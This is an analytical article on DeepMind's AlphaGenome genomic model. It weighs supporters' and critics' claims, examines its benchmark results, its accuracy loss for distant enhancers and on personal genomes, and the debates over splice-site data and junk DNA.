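Several of the scientists who praised AlphaGenome had used it, and some had links to DeepMind. Gareth Hawkes, a geneticist at the University of Exeter, was using it to study rare and common variants linked to obesity and diabetes. He told Gallagher that its predictions help researchers decide what to test in the laboratory and might lead to drugs. He called the model "a big leap", though not a solution to the dark genome. Hawkes later worked with DeepMind on AlphaGenome Atlas, DeepMind's database of predictions, according to NIHR Exeter BRC's *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026). Caleb Lareau of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, who was quoted in DeepMind's 2025 announcement calling AlphaGenome a milestone, also worked with DeepMind on the Atlas. Google DeepMind lists both scientists among the Atlas paper's authors.

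Marc Mansour, a haematologist at University College London, had spent years working out how certain non-coding mutations activate *TAL1*, a leukaemia gene. DeepMind showed him AlphaGenome's predictions for those mutations, and they matched the laboratory findings. He called the result "mind-blowing" in The New York Times (2026). He now uses the model in cancer research but still checks its predictions by experiment.

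Ben Lehner of the Wellcome Sanger Institute said that the institute had tested AlphaGenome on more than half a million new experiments and that the model performed very well. His statement, published in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper on Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome*, includes no performance figures, and he declared some research funding from DeepMind.

Robert Goldstone, head of genomics at the Francis Crick Institute, called AlphaGenome a breakthrough that makes the technology practically useful. Goldstone singled out its performance on splicing, where the DNA follows fairly rigid rules, and called predicting gene activity from DNA alone "an incredible technical feat", even though the model cannot take a person's environment into account. DeepMind has a laboratory at the institute, but Goldstone did not work on AlphaGenome and declared no interests. Goldstone did not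 mention testing the model in the statement.

### The argument in five steps

Put together, the supporters' statements make an argument with five steps. The *Nature* paper tests only part of it.

1. Most variants associated with common diseases lie in non-coding DNA. The paper takes this from earlier research, which supports it well.
2. These variants act by changing how genes are controlled. The paper assumes this too, as does *Cell Research*'s commentary on it, *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome* (2026). The concentration of GWAS variants in open chromatin is good evidence for it, but researchers have confirmed the mechanism at few locations.
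3. AlphaGenome predicts how a variant changes gene control. The paper tests this at length.
4. AlphaGenome can therefore identify the causal variant, the gene it affects, the direction of the effect and the tissue. The paper tests these abilities mostly one at a time, on variants and enhancers whose molecular effects are already known. It brings them together in a case study of *TAL1*.
5. Knowing the gene, direction and tissue suggests a treatment, such as a drug that blocks the gene's product. The paper does not test this.

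Going from predicting gene control to explaining a disease is harder than it looks because it requires four correct answers. If each were right 90 percent of the time and the errors were independent, all four would be right only 66 percent of the time. Real errors probably overlap, so the combined figure would be somewhat higher.

The evidence also varies among the four. Avsec and colleagues tested how well AlphaGenome matches enhancers to genes, using experiments in which researchers had silenced enhancers in living cells and recorded which genes responded. AlphaGenome, with no training on this task, came within 1 percent of a specialised model trained on it. But Avsec and colleagues describe tissue-specific effects as a remaining challenge.

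Even four correct answers might not explain the disease, because a molecular effect can be harmless. Avsec and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the model's use for complex traits, which also depend on what the gene does, how the body develops and the environment. They applied the model to 18,537 GWAS credible sets, but they had no known answers to check most of the predictions against.

### The benchmark record

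AlphaGenome did well on the step that the paper tests. Avsec and colleagues compared it with the strongest outside model for each task. It came first in 22 of 24 tests of track prediction on DNA left out of its training. It equalled or beat the best competitor in 25 of 26 tests of predicting variant effects, up from 24 in the June 2025 announcement.

A tally like this counts a narrow win the same as a large one. Against specialised models, AlphaGenome beat ChromBPNet by 1.6 percent on one type of accessibility track, and Orca by 6.3 percent on contact maps overall and 42.3 percent on the differences between cell types. On variants that change where an RNA copy ends, it scored an auPRC of 0.629, compared with 0.621 for Borzoi.

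Xianghua Li, a geneticist at King's College London, told the Science Media Centre that the model only matches the best existing tools on each individual task. That understates AlphaGenome's lead on the tasks where it won by a wide margin, but it is fair for those where it won narrowly. Li thought the main advance was having so many predictions in one system. David Kelley of Calico, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, told Scientific American that AlphaGenome was "incremental but real progress". He had worked with some of its developers on an earlier model.

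DeepMind chose the tests and designed the scoring methods for its own model. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London therefore preferred to treat the results as only promising until other groups had reproduced them and evaluated the model on tests fixed in advance. But many of the tests use data and benchmarks from outside groups, which left DeepMind less room to choose favourable ones.

### Does the variant raise or lower the gene's activity?

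The improvement's value to a geneticist is clearest in the eQTL tests. Avsec and colleagues tested how well the models could predict whether an eQTL raises or lowers its gene's activity, using eQTLs from 49 GTEx tissues that fine-mapping had identified as probably causal. AlphaGenome's auROC was 0.80, which means that if one activity-raising and one activity-lowering eQTL are picked at random, it gives the activity-raising one the higher score about 80 percent of the time. Borzoi's auROC was 0.75, and random guessing would score 0.50.

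The paper also reports a 25.5 percent improvement over Borzoi in predicting the direction of a variant's effect. This figure sounds much larger than the gap between the two scores because it compares how far each model scores above chance. On the rounded scores, Borzoi is 0.25 above chance and AlphaGenome is 0.30 above, which is 20 percent more.

A researcher can get better accuracy by ignoring variants with small predicted effects. Avsec and colleagues set the cutoff for each model at the point where 90 percent of the remaining predictions had the right direction. AlphaGenome then covered 41 percent of the eQTLs and Borzoi 19 percent. Out of 1,000 eQTLs, the results would be:

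| | AlphaGenome | Borzoi |
|---|---|---|
| Correct direction | 369 | 171 |
| Wrong direction | 41 | 19 |
| No prediction | 590 | 810 |

At the same error rate, AlphaGenome gives usable answers for more than twice as many eQTLs, though most still have none.

All of these variants were already known to be probable eQTLs. Finding disease-causing variants is more like a different task, picking the causal variant from a list of candidates. Avsec and colleagues tested this by mixing the eQTLs with other variants at similar distances from the gene. AlphaGenome's own scores did about as well as Borzoi's, with an auROC of 0.68. The auROC rose to 0.75 when the team trained a second program on known examples to combine AlphaGenome's scores for gene activity, chromatin and other features. The same approach with Borzoi gave 0.71. AlphaGenome's clearest advantage is therefore in predicting what a causal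 variant does, while its advantage in identifying that variant is smaller and depends on extra training.

### How large is the effect?

AlphaGenome predicts the direction of a variant's effect on gene expression much more reliably than its size. For 17,675 eQTLs, Avsec and colleagues compared the model's scores with the effects observed in GTEx, using Spearman's correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). The correlation was 0.50 with plus and minus signs included, but 0.10 when they compared only the sizes.

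The two figures differ so much because a signed ranking rewards a model for getting the direction right. Here is an invented example:

| Variant | Observed effect | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +3 |
| B | +2 | +4 |
| C | −1 | −2 |
| D | −3 | −1 |

Every predicted direction is correct, so A and B rank above C and D in both columns, and the signed correlation is 0.6. Without the signs, the observed sizes are 4, 2, 1 and 3 and the predicted sizes are 3, 4, 2 and 1, which gives a correlation of exactly 0.

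The same thing happens with thousands of variants. Suppose a model gets the direction right with probability *p* but assigns sizes at random. If increases and decreases are equally common and similar in size, its expected signed correlation is:

correlation = ¾ × (2*p* − 1)

A model that always predicted the direction correctly would score 0.75 even with no information about size. Getting it right 83 percent of the time would give a score of 0.50, the same as AlphaGenome's. The signed figure is therefore poor evidence that AlphaGenome can predict size. The same goes for the correlation of 0.73 that Avsec and colleagues report for the eQTLs with the most extreme scores, if it also includes the signs.

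Some of the weakness comes from the GTEx effect sizes themselves, which partly reflect variation among donors. The comparison also includes only variants with effects strong enough for GTEx to detect, and a narrower range of true effect sizes weakens any correlation. The model does better on chromatin accessibility, a more local effect. For one set of variants that alter it, the Pearson correlation (which uses values rather than ranks) was 0.74 when the direction of each effect was included and 0.45 when only its size was compared. The corresponding figures for gene activity were 0.39 and 0.20.

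The scale of the model's predictions may also vary across the genome. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026), a single-author preprint, compared predictions with laboratory measurements for 20,549 variants in 15 regulatory elements. Within 500 letters of a gene's start, the predicted effects were typically spread about twice as widely as the measured ones. Beyond 10,000 letters, they were spread about a tenth as widely. Such laboratory tests take a distant enhancer out of its natural position and may exaggerate its effect, so some of the narrower spread in the predictions could be correct. The exact ratios are also uncertain because the study covered only 15 elements.

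If a variant affects a gene's activity at all, a large predicted drop is therefore fairly good evidence that the variant lowers that activity, but poor evidence of how much. A somewhat larger predicted drop is also poor evidence that one variant has a stronger effect than another, so it is not enough reason on its own to choose between two candidates in a credible set. Quantile scores don't help, because they compare every variant with the same group of common variants, regardless of where in the genome it lies.

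Many users therefore treat the score as a filter. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* kept only predictions with a quantile score above 0.99 or below −0.99, a level that about 1 percent of common variants reach for any given track. The researchers chose this cutoff themselves. A member of the DeepMind team replied "We do not have a recommended cutoff" when a user asked on AlphaGenome's community forum which score should count as evidence that a variant causes disease.

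## The case for caution: distant enhancers and individual genomes

Some researchers accept AlphaGenome's benchmark results but think the model is far from medical use. Katherine Pollard, a data scientist at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, called it "state of the art" in The New York Times but said it was a long way from a tool that doctors could use to scan a patient's genome. AlphaGenome predicts the effect of a single mutation on one standard genome, but any two people's genomes differ at millions of places. A model for health care would have to assess all those differences together, which Pollard called "a much, much harder problem".

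Peter Koo, a computational biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, admired the engineering but thought much work remained. The *Cell Research* commentary he wrote with Murphy and Nagai, *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome*, lists what they consider unresolved. They want the model rigorously tested against experiments that disturb distant regulatory elements. They also want to know how it handles combinations of variants, as in a real person's genome, and changes more complex than a swap of one letter. Finally, they caution that its predictions depend on which cells the training data came from.

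Mark Gerstein of Yale expects to use AlphaGenome, but told The New York Times, "This is not AlphaFold." Biologists around the world adopted AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The comparison sets a high standard, though Gerstein did not name a test that AlphaGenome would have to pass.

### How accuracy falls with distance

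Marc Mansour, who praised the *TAL1* predictions, also said that the model performs less well for variants further from the gene. Avsec and colleagues found the same pattern on every eQTL task they tested. For variants more than 35,000 letters from the gene, AlphaGenome was only slightly better than Borzoi at predicting the direction and size of an effect.

The decline begins at much shorter distances. In the test on variants that change where an RNA copy ends, AlphaGenome's auPRC was 0.762 for variants within 50 letters of the end signal, but 0.629 for all variants within 10,000 letters. Guessing would score about 0.5, because the test matched each true case with one false one.

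A plausible reason is that every gene has a promoter at its start, so the training data contain thousands of examples of how promoter sequence relates to RNA. Enhancers differ from gene to gene in number, position and strength. A model can predict much of a gene's activity while giving distant enhancers too little weight, so training does little to correct this error.

Avsec and colleagues call capturing the influence of elements more than 100,000 letters away "a continuing objective". Some GWAS signals, such as those at *ETS2* and *JAK2*, act over more than twice that distance. The *TAL1* mutation that the *Nature* paper examines most closely is only 7,500 letters from its gene, so the model's success there is weak evidence of how well it handles distant enhancers.

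The predictions with the highest scores mostly had the right direction, regardless of distance. A large predicted effect from a distant variant therefore deserves attention, but a small one is poor evidence that the variant does nothing.

### Linking enhancers to genes

Experiments that silence enhancers are the most direct test of long-range prediction. They use CRISPR interference, in which a disabled CRISPR cutting protein blocks an enhancer without cutting the DNA. A model passes the test if it scores the confirmed enhancer-gene pairs above the other pairs.

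AlphaGenome nearly matched a specialised model and clearly outperformed a ranking by distance alone. It also outperformed Borzoi, especially for enhancers more than 10,000 letters from the gene's start. When Avsec and colleagues added AlphaGenome's predictions to the specialised model, the combination gave the best results yet at every distance. The predictions therefore contained some information about long-range control that the specialised model lacked.

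Both AlphaGenome and Borzoi still underestimated how strongly very distant enhancers affect their genes. A model can rank the right gene first but still predict far too small a change in its activity. Silencing a whole enhancer is also a much larger disturbance than changing one of its DNA letters, so a good result on this test does not guarantee good predictions for single variants.

Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues report in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* (2026) that DeepMind's successor to AlphaGenome links distant enhancers to genes better than a version of the original model retrained for the purpose.

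### Too wide near the gene, too narrow far away

The July 2026 preprint *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* shows how this bias changes with distance. Its laboratory data came from saturation mutagenesis. In this method, researchers make every possible single-letter change in an element, attach each version to a reporter gene and measure how active that gene becomes. The preprint's author scored the same changes with AlphaGenome and compared how widely the two sets of effects were spread at each element:

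ratio = spread of predicted effects ÷ spread of measured effects

The measure of spread uses the median, so a few extreme variants cannot distort it. A ratio of 1 would mean predictions and measurements vary by the same amount. The table groups the preprint's results by distance and also shows the typical correlation between predicted and measured effects within an element.

| Distance from the gene's start | Elements | Median ratio | Median correlation |
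|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 letters | 8 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 9,700 to 10,000 letters | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Over 10,000 letters | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Across the 15 elements, the rank correlation between distance and the ratio was −0.80, which is strong for such a small sample. Some enhancers did not fit the pattern. An enhancer of *BCL11A*, 58,000 letters away, had a ratio of 0.75. An enhancer of *MYC*, 335,000 letters away, had a ratio of 0.20, while one of *SORT1*, only 123,000 letters away, had a ratio of 0.03.

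Part of the mismatch at distant enhancers probably comes from the laboratory test, which moves each enhancer close to the reporter gene. But the test is very unlikely to explain all of it, because the model also underestimated the most distant enhancers in the CRISPR experiments, which silenced enhancers in their natural positions.

The excess at promoters is less certain. For each variant, the author used the largest predicted change across about 400 RNA tracks, whereas each experiment used a single cell line. Taking the maximum over so many tissues tends to widen the predicted spread. The author also used a version of the model labelled FOLD_0, apparently trained on only part of the genome, while Avsec and colleagues used the student model for their variant tests.

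The problem mainly affects predictions of gene activity. In a separate check on 4,800 control variants around 12 genes, the spread of predicted RNA changes shrank about 25-fold from the promoter to 100,000 letters away, while the spread for chromatin accessibility shrank only about twofold. The model can predict accessibility from the letters around the variant, without having to predict how a distant gene will respond. The chromatin predictions may therefore be more useful for a variant in a distant enhancer, although they do not show which gene the variant affects.

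### Why one cutoff misleads

A researcher might keep every variant whose predicted effect on a gene exceeds 0.1 in either direction, a change in RNA of about 10 percent. The promoter of *HBB*, a haemoglobin gene, and the *SORT1* enhancer are two examples. The percentages below assume that effects follow a bell curve around zero and that predictions and measurements share a scale. The real distributions have more extreme values, so the percentages are only illustrative.

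| | *HBB* promoter | *SORT1* enhancer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the gene's start | 47 letters | 122,967 letters |
| Spread of measured effects | 0.119 | 0.237 |
| Spread of predicted effects | 0.687 | 0.008 |
| Variants past 0.1 by measurement | 40% | 67% |
| Variants past 0.1 by prediction | 88% | Almost none |

In the laboratory, changes to the *SORT1* enhancer typically had larger effects than changes to the *HBB* promoter, yet the cutoff keeps most of the *HBB* variants and discards nearly all the *SORT1* ones. Lowering the cutoff does not help, because at 0.016 it would keep only the most extreme 5 percent or so of the *SORT1* predictions but 98 percent of those for *HBB*. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would not help either, because the predictions are too spread out for *HBB* and too tightly clustered for *SORT1*.

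When the author pooled the variants from all 15 elements and ranked them by the size of their raw scores, the auROC for identifying those with a measurable effect was about 0.56, barely above chance. The author proposes judging each score against the normal spread at its own location. This raised the auROC to 0.59, but with only 15 locations the gain could be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval for the gain, −0.08 to +0.14).

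The small gain also suggests that the scale is only part of the problem. If AlphaGenome ranked variants well within each location, putting the locations on a common scale should have helped much more. According to the preprint's conclusion, it does rank them well, but the preprint's figures support this only for some promoters. At the five elements beyond 10,000 letters, the correlation with the measured effects ranged from 0.02 to 0.19.

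Quantile scores for gene activity have the same weakness. But *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* also applied its quantile cutoff to predictions of accessibility, histone marks and transcription factor binding around the variant. Distance from the gene probably matters much less for those predictions.

### From one change to a whole person

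To score a single variant, the model makes predictions for the sequence with and without it, so any mistake about the rest of the window usually occurs in both and largely cancels out. But two people's sequences differ at many places. If they differ at 3 million of the genome's 3 billion letters, a window of 1 million letters contains about 1,000 differences on average. Most of them have no effect on the gene, but the model has to predict this correctly for each one.

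Small errors then add up. If they are independent of one another, the typical total error is:

total error = error per variant × √(number of variants)

If the error per variant is 0.01, or about 1 percent of the gene's RNA, the total error for 1,000 variants is about 0.32. That is enough to hide a real difference of 0.2 between two people, which means one has about 22 percent more RNA than the other. Variants can also interact. One may weaken a motif that matters only if a second variant nearby has left the rest of the enhancer intact, so adding their separate scores may give the wrong answer.

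### Earlier models often got the direction wrong

In *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* (2023), Huang, Shuai and colleagues tested Enformer and three other models using the genomes of 421 people and RNA measurements from each person's laboratory-grown immune cells. For 3,259 genes with at least one known eQTL, they inserted each person's single-letter variants into the reference sequence, predicted the activity of both copies of the gene, and averaged the two predictions.

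They then tested the same predictions in two ways. The first test was whether a model could tell the more active genes from the less active ones within one person, and Enformer's average correlation was 0.55. The second was whether a model could tell people with high activity of a given gene from people with low activity, and the correlations centred near zero for all four models.

The average correlation was near zero partly because strong positive and strong negative correlations cancelled out. A strong negative correlation means that a model's predictions reflect something relevant but in the wrong direction. For example, if one variant causes most of the differences in a gene's activity and the model reverses its effect, the people with the most RNA receive the lowest predictions. This happened with Enformer's predictions for a gene called *SNHG5*. For a given gene, the four models were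 more consistent in the strength of the correlation than in whether it was positive or negative.

Huang and colleagues trained a simple linear model for each gene on data from many people, and these models explained much more of the variation. The DNA therefore contained information that the deep learning models had missed. Distance was only part of the reason. The deep learning models did slightly better on genes whose main eQTL was close by, but many of these genes still had strongly negative correlations.

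### AlphaGenome on personal genomes

Avsec and colleagues did not test AlphaGenome on personal genomes, and acknowledged that predicting from these is a known weakness of such models. *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, an outside preprint from August 2025, compared the model with Enformer on GTEx data and tested whether each predicted the right direction of the differences in gene activity between people. AlphaGenome did significantly better, with an odds ratio of 3.0. For some genes, the correlation was negative with Enformer but positive with AlphaGenome.

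The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. On the usual reading, an odds ratio of 3.0 means that AlphaGenome's odds were three times Enformer's. If Enformer predicted the right direction for 50 percent of genes, AlphaGenome would do so for 75 percent. If Enformer started at 60 percent, AlphaGenome would reach about 82 percent. The ratio measures improvement over a model that did badly, and a model can predict the right direction but still estimate poorly how much people differ. The result is good evidence of progress on the error that Huang and colleagues found, but it is not evidence that the model is accurate enough for patients.

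Another preprint from the summer of 2025, *Assessing large-scale genomic language models in predicting personal gene expression*, was less encouraging. It tested models after training them on data from individual people, and still placed AlphaGenome among those that fall short at predicting an individual's gene expression.

### Would training on real people help?

Neither Enformer nor AlphaGenome learned from real people's variants, so Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026), in *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*, retrained Enformer on genomes and blood RNA from GTEx donors, setting aside some of the 670 donors for testing. They called the result Variformer. For about 300 genes, it predicted differences in expression between the people set aside roughly as well as linear models do. Its estimates of individual variants' effects also improved. Among variants with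 a clear weight in the linear models, Enformer agreed with those models on the direction of the effect 60.2 percent of the time and Variformer 97.4 percent. Retraining Enformer on the same RNA data with the reference genome as input produced no such gain, so the improvement came from training on real genetic differences between people.

The gain did not extend to new genes. On 100 genes left out of training, Variformer did about as well as the original Enformer and much worse than versions trained on those genes. Training on about 11,000 genes did not help, and neither did using a longer stretch of DNA. Variformer had apparently learned which variants matter for particular genes, much as a linear model does, without learning general rules that apply to other genes.

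*BEND 2.0*, a set of benchmarks from November 2026, contains a similar result for a much simpler kind of model. The test used data from 729 people and 557 genes on chromosome 22, with genomes shuffled among people from the same population as a control. At genes from the training data, using a person's own DNA raised the correlation with measured activity by up to 0.062. In gene regions outside the training data, the gain was practically zero. Because the test used linear models and at most 8,000 letters of DNA, it is weak evidence about what a model like AlphaGenome could learn.

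Training on personal genomes may still help models predict the effects of single variants. He, Palamuttam and Danko (2025), in *Training deep learning models on personalized genomic sequences improves variant effect prediction*, found that models trained on matched personal genomes predicted variant effects better, and that the benefit lasted when they adapted the models to new cell types. They attribute the weak predictions of gene activity partly to distant enhancers, so models that handle distant enhancers better might also improve predictions for individual genomes. DeepMind has not trained on personal genomes so far. Gayoso and colleagues trained AlphaGenome 2, like the first version, on the human and mouse reference genomes.

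### Ranking candidates for the laboratory

AlphaGenome's supporters can reply that most geneticists do not need to predict the combined effects of all the variants in a person's genome. A researcher with five candidate variants in a credible set wants to know which to test first. The model can score each variant separately on the same reference background, and the laboratory test often compares two sequences that differ only by that variant. Avsec and colleagues themselves propose using the model to decide which expensive experiments to run. *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants* (2026), for example, combines laboratory work with the model's scores for non-coding variants affecting *RHD*, the gene behind the Rh-positive blood type.

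An inexact ranking can also be useful. In the saturation mutagenesis data, a mutation called C228T had the strongest effect of all 777 changes measured in the promoter of *TERT*, a gene that many cancers switch on. AlphaGenome predicted the direction of the effect correctly but ranked the mutation 14th. The calibration preprint treats this as a failure, but a laboratory that tested AlphaGenome's top 20 changes would have found the mutation, although testing only the top five would have missed it.

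This answers Pollard's objection well for research, but it doesn't answer her point about health care. It also answers the problem of distance less well. For the distant enhancers in the preprint, the model's ranking of single-letter changes was close to random. Distance can also bias the choice of gene. If a variant lies near one gene and far from another, the model may predict a larger change in the nearer gene simply because it underestimates distant effects. A researcher who relied on the largest predicted change could then study the wrong gene at a location like the one on chromosome 21, where the variant acts on *ETS2*, the most distant of the three candidates.

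## The case against AlphaGenome: disputed training data and DNA that may do nothing

Koo, Pollard and Gerstein consider AlphaGenome an advance, even if doctors cannot use it yet. Steven Salzberg, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins University, disagrees. "I see no value in them at all right now," he told The New York Times about AI programs of this kind. Laurence Moran, a biochemist at the University of Toronto, attacked AlphaGenome more broadly in a blog post, *Will AlphaGenome from Google DeepMind help us understand the human genome?* (2026). Both object to the training data rather than the neural network. Salzberg thinks biologists have not yet agreed on the facts such a program needs to learn. Moran thinks much of the data records activity that does nothing for the body.

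### The unfinished list of splice sites

Cells cut and join RNA at sites that have no simple signature, so researchers have spent decades compiling lists of them. The lists differ because researchers disagree about which sites are real. Salzberg told The New York Times that after 25 years of work, "we don't have an agreed-upon gold-standard set."

This is a serious problem for any model that learns from such a list. Suppose a list of 1,000 sites includes 100 false ones and omits 100 true ones. A model that reproduced the list would score 100 percent when tested against it, while a model that found all the true sites and no false ones would score 90 percent. A higher score would mean only closer agreement with the list, and more computing power would not correct the errors. The objection also concerns splicing, the task for which Goldstone praised AlphaGenome most.

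DeepMind's team, however, did not take its splice sites from a published list. They used RNA reads, which are short stretches of sequenced RNA, from the GTEx and ENCODE samples. A read that begins in one exon and ends in another is evidence that a cell joined the two. The team kept a junction from GTEx only if about a tenth of all the samples contained more than one read of it, among other conditions, and discarded any human ENCODE junction that was not in the GTEx set. The ends of the remaining junctions became the splice sites for training. For each site, the team also calculated how often cells use it:

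usage = reads that use the site ÷ (reads that use it + reads that skip it)

A splice site that appears in 98 of 100 reads has a usage of 0.98, and one that appears in 2 of 100 has a usage of 0.02. A plain list of splice sites would not show this difference. Researchers can argue about whether the rare site is "real", but they have less reason to argue about how often it is used.

The team's alignment software used GENCODE, a standard catalogue of human genes, as a guide. A read had to extend only one letter past the join to count towards a junction in GENCODE, but eight letters to count towards any other junction. This slightly favours junctions in the catalogue, although a heavily used junction would show up either way.

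The filtering probably matters more. GTEx covers about 50 tissues, so an average tissue supplies about 2 percent of the samples. Applied as described, the rule would remove a junction that cells make in only one tissue, and the ENCODE data could not restore it. A looser rule would have let in more noise. Salzberg's objection still holds in this narrower form, because the team had to decide which junctions to accept as real, and other experts might have decided differently. Avsec and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaGenome does not fully capture how splicing differs between tissues, and the filter may be one reason.

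Some of their tests did not depend on any list of sites. One used an experiment in which researchers had put exons with rare variants into small artificial genes and measured whether cells still included the exons in the RNA. AlphaGenome's auPRC for picking out the disruptive variants was 0.51, behind the specialised model Pangolin at 0.54 but ahead of SpliceAI at 0.49. AlphaGenome outperformed all its competitors at identifying rare variants that accompany abnormal splicing in GTEx donors. In one donor, the loss of four letters in the gene *DLG1* made artery cells skip an exon. AlphaGenome predicted that the usual junctions would disappear and a new one would bypass the exon.

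A program that had only memorised a faulty list would not do this well, so "no value at all" is too strong. But Salzberg is right that nobody can calculate what share of true splice sites the model finds, because nobody has a complete list of them. His argument is weaker outside splicing, which accounts for 1,472 of the 5,930 human tracks. The other tracks record quantities such as the amount of RNA or the openness of chromatin, which the model can learn without a list of true sites.

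### Activity without a purpose

Moran thinks about 90 percent of human DNA is junk, meaning that it could change without doing any harm. Junk DNA can still be active. A particular eight-letter motif should occur by chance about once every 65,536 (4⁸) letters, which is about 46,000 times on each strand of a genome of 3 billion letters. Transcription factors bind to some of these copies, the chromatin may open there, and the cell may occasionally copy the nearby DNA into RNA. Laboratory instruments record this activity just as they record that of a working enhancer.

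According to *Carl Zimmer writes about AlphaGenome* (2026), a second post by Moran, curators of gene databases deliberately accept many false entries to avoid missing real ones. GENCODE's release 46 had about 28,000 non-coding genes, which make RNA but no protein, and release 49 has 43,462. Moran believes only about 1,000 such genes exist. He expects AlphaGenome to "perpetuate the misinformation in the current databases", because it cannot tell a variant that damages a working element from one that disturbs a meaningless element.

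Part of this criticism rests on a misunderstanding of how AlphaGenome works. The model learns to predict measurements from DNA sequence. Moran, who said he was guessing, thought it compared a sequence with a reference genome on which DeepMind had marked the known functions. DeepMind's team used GENCODE to guide the splicing alignments and to locate genes and their exons in tests. The disputed non-coding genes matter little, since Avsec and colleagues write that their training data and tests focus heavily on protein-coding genes.

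His main objection is that the measurements themselves include activity that serves no purpose, and nothing in the training distinguishes it from the rest. This objection applies however the model uses GENCODE. AlphaGenome's supporters can reply that the model predicts what a cell does, whether or not the body benefits. If a stretch of DNA with no function is open in liver cells, a model that predicts open chromatin there is correct. That is a good defence against the charge of repeating errors, but supporters who use it also concede that the model's predictions cannot show whether the body needs the element that a variant disturbs.

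### Three claims about 98 percent

Press reports about AlphaGenome often mention "98 percent", but they use the figure for different claims. One is that about 98 percent of the letters in the genome are non-coding, which is correct. Another is that more than 98 percent of the variants observed in people are non-coding, a figure Avsec and colleagues take from the genomes of 150,119 people in UK Biobank, a British research database.

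The third claim is that the whole 98 percent controls genes. Scientific American described "the 98 percent of DNA that doesn't make proteins" as dark matter and wrote that it "controls when and how genes turn on or off". The third claim does not follow from the other two. Mutations occur throughout the genome, so the first two figures would be the same whether 80 percent or 10 percent of the DNA mattered.

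The term "dark genome" adds to the confusion. BioWorld's *Deepmind's AI model predicts the effect of variants in dark genome* (2026) uses it for all non-coding DNA, including promoters and enhancers that biologists have studied for decades. "Dark" also suggests instructions that nobody has read yet, although some of this DNA may contain none. Moran observes in *Carl Zimmer writes about AlphaGenome* that scientists who believe in junk DNA often call the genome "messy", while their opponents prefer words like "mysterious".

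Still, AlphaGenome does not depend on the third claim being true. Protein-coding sequence makes up about 1.2 percent of the genome. If Moran is right that only 10 percent of the genome matters, the non-coding part of that is 8.8 percent of the genome, about seven times the coding part. That leaves plenty of non-coding DNA where a variant could cause disease, although most non-coding variants would lie outside it.

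### ENCODE's 80 percent

The strongest apparent support for a mostly working genome came from the ENCODE consortium's *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (2012). It assigned "biochemical functions" to 80.4 percent of the genome. The consortium counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it encoded a product, such as a protein or an RNA, or showed a reproducible biochemical signature, such as a bound protein. One kind of activity in one of 147 cell types was enough. The consortium's separate figures show how much the total depends on what one counts:

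| Type of DNA | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| Protein-coding sequence | 1.22% |
| All exons of protein-coding genes | 2.94% |
| Open chromatin in any of the main cell types | 3.9% |
| Bound by at least one of the proteins tested | 8.1% |
| Copied into long RNA molecules, or in a known exon | 62% |
| Any of the activities measured | 80.4% |

RNA makes the largest difference. Known exons account for only 5.5 percent of the DNA in the 62 percent row, and most of the rest is in introns. An intron may contain a splicing signal or an enhancer, but that a cell copies an intron into RNA is poor evidence that every letter in it matters.

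Combining many cell types also inflates the total. Suppose that each cell type had meaningless activity in 1 percent of its DNA, at places unrelated to those in the other cell types. The share of the genome active in at least one of 147 cell types would be:

share = 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁷ ≈ 77 percent

Real cell types share much of their activity, so the total would grow more slowly. But the total could be very large even if most of the activity has no purpose.

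Critics soon objected that ENCODE had used "an extremely loose definition" of function, as *The Case for Junk DNA* recounts. The consortium later narrowed its definition in *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, which counts a biochemical activity as functional only if it has a mechanistic role in controlling genes or the genome. A scientist interviewed in the Broad Institute's *How massive datasets generated at Broad are powering the latest AI models* now says ENCODE showed that "maybe 20 percent" of the genome has an apparent regulatory or functional role. *A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* combined 22 kinds of evidence, including conservation and biochemical signals, and classified 33.3 percent of the genome as probably functional.

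Biochemical maps can also miss working DNA. An enhancer that acts for only a few days in an embryo, or only during an infection, appears on a map only if somebody measured the right cells at the right time.

### What evolution has kept

A different approach is to ask which DNA natural selection has protected. If a stretch of DNA does nothing, mutations there have no effect on survival and accumulate freely over millions of years. If the stretch matters, selection removes many of them. Researchers therefore compare the DNA of different species and look for places that have changed less than expected. In a simple form:

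constraint = 1 − (observed differences ÷ expected differences)

If two species differ at 30 of every 100 letters in DNA that does nothing, an enhancer with 12 differences per 100 letters has a constraint of 1 − 12/30, or 0.6. This suggests that selection removed about 60 percent of the changes in the enhancer. *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* cited earlier estimates that 3 to 8 percent of the genome is under such selection. Later estimates are about 8 to 11 percent, including coding DNA.

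These figures are better evidence of usefulness than biochemical activity is, but they are probably somewhat low, because elements that arose recently have had little time to show constraint. The ENCODE consortium found signs of selection in primate-specific elements when it analysed them as a group, so at least some of them matter. An element can also keep its function while its sequence changes, because a transcription factor can bind despite some variation in its motif, and one motif can replace another nearby.

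Phan, Zehnder and colleagues (2025) compared likely enhancers in the hearts of mouse and chicken embryos, and found recognisably similar sequences for only about 10 percent of them. Moran took this to mean that around 90 percent of the likely enhancers do nothing useful. Readers of his blog argued over this example, and one pointed out that the two species last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago, which is long enough for working enhancers to change beyond recognition or be replaced. The comparison cannot show which explanation is right, and comparing more closely related species would be more informative.

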